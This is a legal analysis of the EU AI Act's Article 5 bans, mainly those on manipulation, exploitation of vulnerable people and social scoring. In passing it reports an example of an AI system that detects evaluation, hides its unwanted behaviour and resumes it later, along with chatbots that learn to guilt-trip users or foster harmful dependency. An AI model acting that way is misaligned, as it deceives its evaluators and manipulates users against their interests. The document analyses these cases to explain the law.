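# Manipulation and discrimination banned by the EU AI Act, and how they arise as an AI system is built and used

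## The AI Act's bans and the four stages of an AI system's life

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for supplying and using AI systems in the EU, and its Article 5 bans a handful of specific practices. Some of these practices manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Others score, profile or sort people in ways that can disadvantage some groups. The Act contains no general ban on discriminatory AI, and most biased systems fall under rules other than Article 5.

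The fullest official interpretation of Article 5 is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025, "the Guidelines"). The Commission, the EU's executive body, released them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal website. The Guidelines are not binding, and the notice that came with them, the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Their examples are therefore good evidence, but no guarantee, of how authorities will treat similar systems.

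### A product-safety law

The Act takes its structure from the EU's rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of it is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that goods can circulate in a single market. Three of the bans, where they concern law enforcement, are based on the treaty's data protection article instead. Product-safety law is meant to prevent harm, so a manufacturer has to keep a dangerous toy off the shelves before it hurts a child. The Act places a comparable duty on suppliers of AI systems, and market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe goods off sale, enforce it.

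The Act sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, and the European Commission divides the risk into four tiers. The practices banned by Article 5 form the top tier, "unacceptable risk". High-risk systems, the second tier, are lawful but must meet strict requirements; the Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among them. Systems in the third tier have only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The remaining systems carry minimal risk or none, and the Act leaves them unregulated apart from voluntary codes of conduct.

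The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026. It also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

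### The ten bans

| Point of Article 5(1) | Banned practice | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Manipulation |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same kind of result | Manipulation |
| (ba), since December 2026 | Generating or altering realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent | Neither (sexual abuse) |
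| (bb), since December 2026 | Generating or altering child sexual abuse material | Neither (sexual abuse) |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment out of context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Discrimination |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Discrimination |
| (e) | Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Neither (surveillance) |
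| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Discrimination |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union | Discrimination |
| (h) | Live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | Discrimination, in part |

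The European Commission counts nine bans because it treats the two on sexual imagery as one. Guides written before the Digital Omnibus list eight.

The labels in the last column are an interpretation of what each ban is for and do not appear in the Act. They draw partly on *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that connects four of the bans with unequal treatment. According to the guide, social scoring threatens the right to non-discrimination, and emotion recognition is unreliable because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. Biometric sorting can lead a business to refuse service to people it assumes belong to a certain ethnic group, and errors in live identification can produce biased results by age, ethnicity, gender or disability. Crime prediction belongs with these because profiling judges people by traits they share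 with others, regardless of what they have done. The "neither" entries are not clear-cut. The European Parliament and Council, in their reasons for the ban on non-consensual imagery, describe such material as violence against women in particular and cite the right to non-discrimination among the rights at stake.

Each ban is narrower than its short title suggests. The Bundesnetzagentur points out that a ban applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions.

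### Where biased systems fall

Suppose an employer buys a program that sorts CVs, and the program ranks women below equally qualified men. No point of Article 5 covers biased CV-sorting as such. From December 2027, when the high-risk requirements for hiring tools start to apply, the provider will have to meet standards on data governance, transparency and human oversight, but it may go on selling the product. Equality law forbids the employer to discriminate, whether or not software did the ranking. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, governs what happens to the applicants' personal data. Until the high-risk requirements apply, these two older bodies of law provide most of the protection.

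Article 5 bans a call centre from using voice recognition to track its employees' anger, unless it does so for medical or safety reasons. The danger of discriminatory results is one reason for the ban, but an authority does not have to show that the software misreads one ethnic group more often than another. A provider who removed every measurable bias from such a system would still be barred from selling it for that purpose.

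The facts of a case can move a system from one tier to another. Credit scoring is normally a high-risk use, but the European Commission regards it as banned where it meets all the conditions for social scoring. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems in high-risk fields from the high-risk category, but not from the bans in Article 5. The bans apply to old and new systems alike, whereas the high-risk requirements will apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in design or, for systems meant for public authorities, by August 2030.

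The European Commission notes that an AI system that Article 5 does not ban may still break data protection, equality or consumer law. It also notes that nobody may use an exception in Article 5 to justify breaking another EU law.

### The acts and actors that trigger a ban

Article 3(1), quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", so the bans can apply even if nobody wrote down a harmful goal. The system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the definition covers a fixed credit model as well as one that keeps learning. The bans also apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

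The Act gives duties to several groups, of which providers and deployers matter most here. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. Providers outside the EU come under the Act if they supply systems in the EU or if people in the EU use the output. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, which the European Commission takes to mean being responsible for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. When an employee uses a system at work, the deployer is therefore the employer. A public body that builds a system and then uses it is both provider and deployer. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, but the company that supplied the system is still a provider.

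A ban applies when one of them commits one of three acts.

Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The system can be supplied through any channel, including an app, a download, cloud access or a component inside a physical product. Free software also counts. Open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act, but not from Article 5.

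Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system in the EU, for its intended purpose. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that builds a scoring system in-house to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances. Deploying the system puts it into service even though the authority doesn't sell it.

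The Act does not define "use". Under the Guidelines, the term covers any moment after release, the integration of a system into a larger process, and misuse, even misuse the provider could not have foreseen. An employer that uses a general emotion-recognition tool on its staff breaks the ban even if the provider's terms of use forbid this. Live biometric identification is an exception to the three-part pattern because only its use is illegal, so the police may still buy the system.

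For the two newest bans, the article itself sets out the responsibilities of providers and deployers. A provider breaks the bans if generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material deliberately, so an accidental image does not count. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the February 2025 Guidelines do not cover these bans. For now, the main aid to interpreting the bans is the amending law's recitals, its official statement of reasons.

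The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover a system used for one of these purposes and also by the police.

### Research before release

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before release from the Act, in the wording reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A developer may therefore build a chatbot that uses manipulative techniques and study it in the laboratory without breaking Article 5. Releasing the chatbot to consumers would break Article 5 if the other conditions were met. The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that early experiments help make later products safe. Data protection law and ethical standards for research still apply during this work.

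Article 2(6) separately excludes AI systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI stimuli. Under Recital 25, reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it for research.

The exclusion for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In an example from the Guidelines, a city wants to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the system to identify. The trial is still real-world testing even though the volunteers agreed to it, so the city must comply with the Act in full unless it runs the test in a regulatory sandbox (a trial environment under an authority's supervision) or under the special regime for real-world testing in Articles 60 and 61.

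The law is less settled when a company never releases a system and uses it only among its own staff. This matters in practice for AI developers. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He argues that such use can amount to putting into service, since the definition includes supply "for own use", while testing before internal deployment arguably remains outside the Act. He still considers the matter open, largely because of the exclusion for scientific research. The Guidelines support him on the main point, as they expressly count in-house development and deployment as putting into service. A company that ran a banned emotion-recognition system on its own employees would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that it had never sold the system.

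### Four stages

Harm can enter a system at several points, and it is easier to trace if one divides the system's life into four stages:

- **Concept.** Somebody decides what the system is for, what it should predict or maximise, and which data it will learn from.
- **Training.** Developers fit a model to the data and often adjust it further with a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase.
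- **Deployment.** A provider or deployer builds the model into a product or a decision process, writes its instructions, designs its interface and puts it to work on real people.
- **Post-market.** After release come updates, changes in how people use the system, and new training data that its own outputs may have shaped.

This division into stages is analytical and does not come from the Act, whose bans apply from the moment a system is released or first used. The stages can overlap. For example, a company that retrains a chatbot on its customers' ratings is training a model in the post-market stage, and the new version has to comply as soon as customers receive it.

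Article 2(8) usually exempts the concept and training stages from the Act, but decisions made in those stages can still matter after release. The European Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. For example, the designers of a companion chatbot might choose time spent in the app as their measure of success, and training might then reward whatever replies keep lonely users talking. Article 5 does not apply while the model stays in the laboratory, but those two choices may determine whether the product is lawful once it is released.

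In paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, the European Commission calls for compliance "during all phases of the AI lifecycle", with continued monitoring and updates so that a system that was lawful at launch does not later fall under a ban. How much each party must do depends on its control over the system and on who is best placed to prevent the harm.

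## The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people

The first two bans in Article 5 protect people's ability to make up their own minds. Point (a) is mainly about how an AI system influences people, and point (b) about whom it influences. Both apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes serious harm or is reasonably likely to, so a chatbot that merely nudges, flatters or oversells may be lawful under both.

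The European Commission breaks the ban on manipulation into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
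4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition.

### The technique

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique, so most of the detail comes from the Guidelines.

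Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. The European Commission's examples include images that flash past too quickly to notice during a video and spoken messages masked by other sounds. EU media law already bans such methods in audiovisual advertising. The Commission also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another, and altering people's sense of time to make them impatient or dependent. Recital 29 of the AI Act describes subliminal components more narrowly, as stimuli that people cannot perceive. Someone who falls for misdirection could have seen everything on the screen, so an authority would have a weaker case against misdirection than against hidden images.

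The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those "designed or objectively aim[ing]" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. Examples include background audio that makes users anxious and persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. According to Recital 29, the ban also protects people who are aware of the technique but cannot resist it.

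Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. One example is a scam chatbot that imitates a relative's voice. The European Commission also includes a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its unwanted behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Such a system deceives its evaluators, so the decision it distorts would presumably be their approval of it.

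The Commission doesn't usually count a chatbot's ordinary factual errors as deception, particularly where the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and where the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive fields such as health, education or elections. The Act's transparency duties include labelling artificial content and making chatbots disclose that they are machines. The Commission sees these duties as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but it does not treat a label as a complete defence, because people can be misled by content they know to be artificial.

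### Material distortion and the average person

The idea of material distortion comes from the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a consumer law that forbids traders to mislead or pressure their customers. Under the directive, an authority only has to establish that a misleading practice is likely to affect the purchasing decisions of an "average consumer". It doesn't have to prove that anyone bought something because of the practice.

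This average consumer is a legal benchmark, which the European Commission describes as a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, with allowance for social, cultural and linguistic factors. The test is not statistical, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of customers were misled. Even accurate information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. In a 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this consumer's decisions.

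For the AI Act, the Commission adapts the benchmark to an average individual in the group that the system targets. The authority asks whether the technique is likely to appreciably impair that individual's decision-making. Where the average is hard to assess or unhelpful, the authority may look at a specific person instead. The Commission has in mind manipulation closely tailored to one person and harmful effects on particular vulnerable groups.

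The individual perspective is likely to matter a great deal for chatbots. A countdown timer on a shopping site looks the same to every visitor, so it makes sense to ask how an average visitor would react. But suppose a companion chatbot has learned over months of conversation that a user fears being abandoned, and brings this up whenever she wants to cancel her subscription. An authority wouldn't learn much by asking how an average user would respond to those messages, since no other user receives them.

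It is debatable how far the analogy with consumer law extends. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), a legal analysis of the Act's first draft, quotes the directive as covering practices that distort behaviour or are likely to distort it. In the final Act, the words "reasonably likely" apply to the harm, not to the distortion. If nobody can show that the objective was to distort behaviour, the practice must have that effect, "thereby causing" people to decide differently. The European Commission nevertheless considers it enough that the system is capable of such an effect, judged by scientific knowledge and by what is known about the system's influence on people in real life. This reading suits a law meant to prevent harm, but a company facing a fine could point out that legislators knew the directive's wording and didn't copy it.

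### Significant harm and its cause

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, the European Commission suggests looking at:

- how severe it is;
- its context, including the cumulative effect of several actions;
- its scale and intensity, including how many people it affects;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

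Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. Deaths, injuries that seriously affect health and the destruction of property reach it, and so do systems that encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Psychological harm is harder to judge because it may build up slowly and is hard to measure. The Commission's example is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make its users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. According to Recital 29, harm that accumulates over time counts.

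The causal link only has to be plausible, and the harm doesn't have to have happened yet. According to the European Commission, an authority should ask whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took suitable measures against it. Such measures include clear information about the system's limits, controls for the user, and compliance with relevant laws and industry standards. Providers and deployers are not responsible for outside factors that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee. For example, if a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knows nothing about, the provider has not broken the ban.

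### A well-being chatbot that recommends dangerous exercise

The European Commission illustrates the ban with a chatbot that its provider intends to help people live healthily by giving tailored advice on psychological and physical exercises. Instead, the chatbot exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and steers them towards unhealthy habits or dangerous activities, such as excessive sport without rest or water. The table applies each condition to this case. The illustrative variations in the last column do not come from the Guidelines.

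| Condition | The chatbot in the example | A variation that would probably be lawful under point (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Release or use | The provider supplies it to users in the EU | The provider only tests it in the laboratory |
| Technique | It exploits individual users' vulnerabilities | It gives the same poor training plan to everyone, without pressure or deception |
| Material distortion | Certain users follow advice they would not otherwise have followed | Users already train this way, and the chatbot only records their sessions |
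| Significant harm | A heart attack or another serious health problem is reasonably likely | Sore muscles are the worst likely result |
| Causal link | The harm comes from following the advice, and one could reasonably expect some users to follow it | The harm comes from events outside the app that the provider could not foresee |

The Commission concludes that the ban applies even if the provider did not intend the behaviour or its consequences. In its view, it is enough that the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

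The Commission's example does not specify which of the three kinds of technique the chatbot uses, although exploiting vulnerabilities sounds most like manipulation. In a real case, the technique could decide the outcome. Dangerous advice alone may make a product unsafe, but an authority would want to see more before calling it manipulative, such as messages that shame users for resting or praise that the chatbot reserves for those who train through pain.

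### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of the techniques covered by point (a). The other conditions are largely the same, but the method does not have to involve anything hidden or false. The European Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a way that harms the person or others.

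Age covers children under 18 and older people. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that keeps children playing by offering digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. For older people, the typical danger is a system that aims scams or deceptive offers at those whose cognitive capacity has declined.

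Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. A therapeutic chatbot would exploit disability if it used the limited intellectual capacity of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The European Commission regards an app that disabled people cannot use as inaccessible but not exploitative, because it doesn't target their vulnerability.

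A specific social or economic situation means belonging to a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic and religious minorities. The situation can also be temporary, as with unemployment, heavy debt or migration status. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm targeting advertisements for predatory loans at desperate people in low-income postcodes. Data that reflect wealth only loosely, such as the model of someone's phone or how often they travel, would not be enough. An accidental bias against poorer people is not automatically exploitation, but it may become so if the provider or deployer knows about it and fails to act.

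Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, since anyone can be lonely, but the Commission adds that exploiting it may still fall under point (a). An authority dealing with a companion app that exploits lonely adults would therefore generally have to prove a forbidden technique and an impaired decision. Point (b) could protect a lonely fourteen-year-old, but only if the app exploits a susceptibility that comes from the child's age.

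The biggest difference between the legal tests is that point (b) doesn't require the system to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says this is because the people concerned are vulnerable, which already reduces their capacity to make such decisions and to protect themselves. The system must still materially distort behaviour. An authority would therefore need to show that the toy substantially influenced what children did and that serious injury was likely. It wouldn't need to examine how well a six-year-old could have weighed up the risks without the toy.

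The harm must be significant under point (b) too, but the same risk can be more serious for a child or a disabled person. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach where the danger is uncertain. It also counts harm to groups under point (b) because Recital 29 refers to groups for both bans, although the article mentions them only in point (a).

### Which ban applies

When a system seems to fall under both points, the European Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. If the exploitation works regardless of a person's specific vulnerability, point (a) takes precedence, as with rapid image flashes that influence what people buy. If the system targets a group vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation, point (b) applies, as with insurance offers that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity. Manipulation that exploits some other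 weakness, such as grief, may come under point (a).

On this approach, the well-being chatbot falls under point (a) because it exploits many kinds of individual vulnerability. A version aimed at teenagers' worries about their bodies would fall under point (b), where the authority would have less to prove.

The distinction is harder to draw when a system adapts to each user. The same chatbot might exploit one user's age, another's debts and a third's bereavement, even though no one chose a target group. The Commission's wording is open to interpretation here, since it refers both to targeting a vulnerable group and to aiming to exploit its vulnerabilities. An authority could probably examine different users' cases under different points, although the Guidelines do not cover this.

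### Persuasion, advertising and companionship

Persuasion also changes people's decisions, so the European Commission looks at several features together to distinguish it from manipulation. In persuasion, the system's aims are open, and people get accurate information that they are able to evaluate. Manipulation is mostly covert, often exploits psychological weaknesses and tends to benefit the manipulator at the person's expense.

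Two of the Commission's examples involve software that reads customers' emotions. In the first, customers know about the software and the company uses it to give them better support, which is persuasion. In the second, the company hides the software and uses it to offer products at higher prices when a customer is most likely to buy, which is manipulation. This manipulation does not automatically break Article 5, because an authority would also have to show significant harm, and slightly overpaying for a pair of shoes is unlikely to qualify.

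Consent can also affect whether a practice is banned. A language-learning program may use subliminal techniques if it discloses them and users freely agree. Under Recital 29, the bans also do not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy that meets medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent.

Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. An advertiser may therefore use AI to match advertisements to people's preferences, but it can't rely on the recital if its advertisements use a forbidden technique or exploit a vulnerability in a seriously harmful way. The European Commission considers a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion if it complies with data protection and consumer law, but such compliance doesn't guarantee that the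 practice is lawful.

The bans also do not cover systems that manipulate people but are unlikely to do serious harm. The Commission's examples include simulated phishing attacks that train employees to spot real ones, and a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The chatbot's users may feel some temporary stress and discomfort, but the benefits to their health outweigh these effects.

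A companion app can be lawful or banned. The European Commission accepts one that has a human-like design and recognises emotions to be more appealing, even if this makes users more engaged, as long as it avoids other manipulative or deceptive practices likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The unlawful companion described earlier also has human-like features and keeps its users engaged. The two differ mostly in their effect on users, which a provider may not know until people have used the app for months.

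### Whether anyone must intend the manipulation

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, required intent. It covered systems that used subliminal techniques or exploited a specific group's vulnerabilities "in order to" distort behaviour. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few vendors would admit to this intent. They also noted that a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

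The final text is broader. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that, following amendments from the European Parliament, legislators added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones. They also extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without being intended to. But manipulative techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative, which seems to restore part of the intent requirement that the new wording removed.

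A provider need not intend to cause harm, as Recital 29 states expressly. Nor does the provider need to intend to distort behaviour, because the article covers systems that have this effect even if it is not their objective. The remaining dispute is whether a person has to choose the manipulative technique.

Recital 29 is not much help on this question, partly because it retains a sentence almost unchanged from the 2021 draft, when intent was still a condition. The sentence says that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion results from outside factors beyond the provider's control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the earlier version. In the final Act, the sentence has little relevance to intent, and the European Commission relies on it mainly for the rule about unforeseeable causes.

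The European Commission says the ban on harmful manipulation can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human reviewers rate its outputs more highly when it uses them, and the ban applies to what the system does. In support, the Commission cites the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit objectives. However, it does not consider a system to be using purposefully manipulative techniques if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

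These two positions can be reconciled if the test is whether manipulation helps the system reach its objective, regardless of whether anyone wanted it to. Suppose training rewards a chatbot for long conversations, and it learns to make users feel guilty when they try to leave. Nobody planned this, but the guilt helps the system achieve what training rewarded, and in that sense it serves a purpose. If a recipe assistant occasionally phrased a suggestion too forcefully, and this did nothing for its performance, the behaviour would be incidental. The test seems sensible, but it is an interpretation, because the Guidelines do not define "incidental".

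The requirement of precautions is harder to explain. If incidental behaviour isn't purposeful, it should fall outside this part of the ban even if the provider was careless, and taking care doesn't make purposeful behaviour incidental. By adding this requirement, the European Commission shifts the question from purpose to whether the provider could have foreseen serious harm and what it did about it. Its analysis of the well-being chatbot makes the same shift, since it depends on what the chatbot can do to users and on the provider's lack of precautions.

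The result resembles a test of negligence. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, the legal scholar Krook (2025) similarly reads intention in the Act as reasonable foreseeability. He cites a recital from the Parliament's draft of July 2023, but the sentence he relies on, about not needing an intention to harm, remains in the final Recital 29 with only small changes.

A court might not accept the Commission's reading. In ordinary language "purposefully" suggests a person with a purpose, and the Commission wants the bans to be read narrowly. The words "or the effect" don't rule out a requirement of human intent, because they could still cover a provider that deliberately used a manipulative technique, expecting it to have only a slight influence, and found that it badly distorted behaviour. Even so, the Commission's reading seems better suited to a product-safety law, because if human purpose were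 necessary, a provider would be safer legally the less it knew about what its system had learned.

An authority may not need to show purpose if a technique is deceptive. Grammatically, "purposefully" could apply to both "manipulative" and "deceptive", but the European Commission applies it only to "manipulative" and says a technique can count as deceptive if it has the effect of deceiving people. An authority unsure about purpose might therefore prefer to argue, where the facts allow, that a chatbot deceived its users.

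### Whether the bans are too narrow

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that the manipulation bans in the 2021 draft "may have little practical impact". They thought the examples in the Commission's briefings bordered on fantasy. In one example, an inaudible sound makes lorry drivers stay on the road longer than is safe, and AI finds the most effective frequency.

They objected mainly to the requirement of harm. They argued that harm is difficult to prove because it can accumulate without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold. They also described a case the draft did not address, in which one company's system classifies people by their emotions and another company uses the classification to harm them. Finally, they thought consumer law already covered most of what the bans prohibited.

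Legislators addressed several of these complaints. They dropped the requirement of intent, added harm to groups in point (a), extended point (b) to social and economic situations, and mentioned accumulated harm in the recital. They also added financial harm. But the final Act is narrower than the draft in one respect, because it requires the harm to be "significant", whereas the draft required only that it be physical or psychological. In principle, the ban now covers a slow decline in someone's well-being, but only once it becomes serious.

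Krook shows how hard the conditions could be to prove, using the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. Krook considers "purposefully" an exceptionally high bar in such a case, particularly since the man's death did not serve the company's interest in keeping his attention. Causation would also be difficult to prove, because he was already in despair and his death could hardly be attributed to the chatbot alone.

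These difficulties are real, but Krook may overstate them. His summary of the article mentions the objective of distorting behaviour but omits the alternative, the effect of distorting it, which an authority could rely on instead. The Guidelines also require a plausible causal link, but the chatbot need not be the only cause. It would be harder to establish that the conversations led the man to a decision he would not otherwise have taken, because conversation logs could show only what the chatbot wrote.

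For comparison, Krook cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. The coroner found that she died while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. Krook treats this as a precedent for cumulative harm. The finding is evidence that an official inquiry can recognise an algorithm as one of several causes, but a British inquest does not determine liability or bind anyone who applies the AI Act.

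Krook also doubts that labels protect users who have formed an emotional bond with a chatbot, since people can become attached to it even when they know it is a machine. He cites mixed research on whether labels make people more or less trusting. In one study, funded by Meta, users trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. This weakens the case for treating disclosure as an important safeguard, at least for companion and therapy apps.

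In *The AI Act Manipulation Gap*, the legal scholar Boine (2025) makes a broader criticism, calling the ban "critically under-inclusive". She argues that its focus on subliminal and purposeful methods is outdated and assumes that people are more rational than they are. She proposes to define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". Her doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), presents AI companions as a case in which such gaps cause tangible harm, from emotional distress to severe psychological manipulation. The Guidelines partly address these criticisms by covering techniques that nobody intended and by taking cognitive biases into account. They cannot change the harm threshold, which is in the Act itself.

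The threshold of significant harm excludes some cases that are not trivial. The Future of Privacy Forum compares it with the General Data Protection Regulation's rule on automated decisions, which depends on whether a person is significantly affected. Automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

The European Commission argues that all the bans should be read narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Another reason for a narrow reading is that Article 5 can take a whole system off the market, along with any benefits it has for other users, whereas a company can often correct an unfair advertisement and keep its product on sale.

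Other laws cover much of what the bans leave out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using "dark patterns", interfaces that mislead or pressure people into choices they don't intend. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly, and general product-safety law covers risks to mental as well as physical health. The European Commission also lists special rules on political advertising.

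However, the consumer directive covers only commercial decisions, and the rule on dark patterns covers only the interfaces of online platforms. A standalone chatbot that gradually persuades an adult to withdraw from friends, without selling anything, fits neither well. Data protection and product-safety law might apply, but they were not written to address that kind of influence.

Both bans also apply only when the harm comes about through somebody's distorted behaviour. In the Guidelines, the Commission had listed the generation of child sexual abuse material among its examples of serious harm under point (b). But in its May 2026 review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it concluded that neither point covers systems that produce such material or non-consensual sexual images, because they do not manipulate the victims into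 harmful behaviour. The two bans added in December 2026 fill that gap.

In the same review, the European Commission considered that the existing bans cover the most harmful cases of addictive design and dark patterns, and potentially the most harmful self-help chatbots. It nevertheless put AI companions and mental-support chatbots under close monitoring. For scams, it wants to see how national authorities interpret significant financial harm. It also acknowledged a lack of practical experience with the bans, so the examples in the Guidelines were still largely untested.

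## The bans on social scoring, crime prediction and sorting people by biometric data

Points (c), (d) and (g) of Article 5 ban certain ways of using AI to assess people, whereas the manipulation bans concern how a system influences them. Point (c) covers certain ways of scoring people, point (d) covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, and point (g) covers attempts to infer facts such as race or sexual orientation from people's faces, voices or bodies. An authority applying these bans doesn't have to show significant harm or prove discrimination in the legal sense, although the risk of discrimination is one of the reasons for all three.

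### What counts as social scoring

The European Commission's most extreme example of social scoring is a government that rates its citizens on their social contacts, online activity, purchases and punctuality in paying bills. People with low scores then have trouble travelling, renting a flat or finding a job. But Article 5(1)(c) also covers much more ordinary systems, in companies as well as public bodies. It applies if a case meets three conditions:

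1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
3. The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. This treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to people's social behaviour or its gravity.

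The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Evaluation involves some judgement about a person, but classification does not have to, so sorting people by age or height can meet this part of the test.

The requirement that the data cover a period of time excludes a one-off grade that uses data from a single, very specific context. In the European Commission's example, a migration authority uses cameras and motion sensors in refugee camps to work out who might abscond, and the system meets the requirement if its data span a period of time. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, infer that a single analysis is enough as long as the data cover a period. The Council of Europe published their handbook for equality bodies, the national institutions that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination.

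"Social behaviour" includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. "Personal characteristics" range from sex, ethnicity and health to income, address and type of car. Known characteristics are those somebody has entered into the system, and they can usually be verified. Inferred characteristics are derived from other information, normally by an AI system, and predicted ones are estimated from patterns. The ban can apply to all three kinds, though the European Commission thinks the differences between them may affect how accurate and fair a score is, particularly where the data are hard to check. Almost anything an organisation might record about a person counts as social behaviour or a personal characteristic, so whether a score is lawful depends mostly on the third condition.

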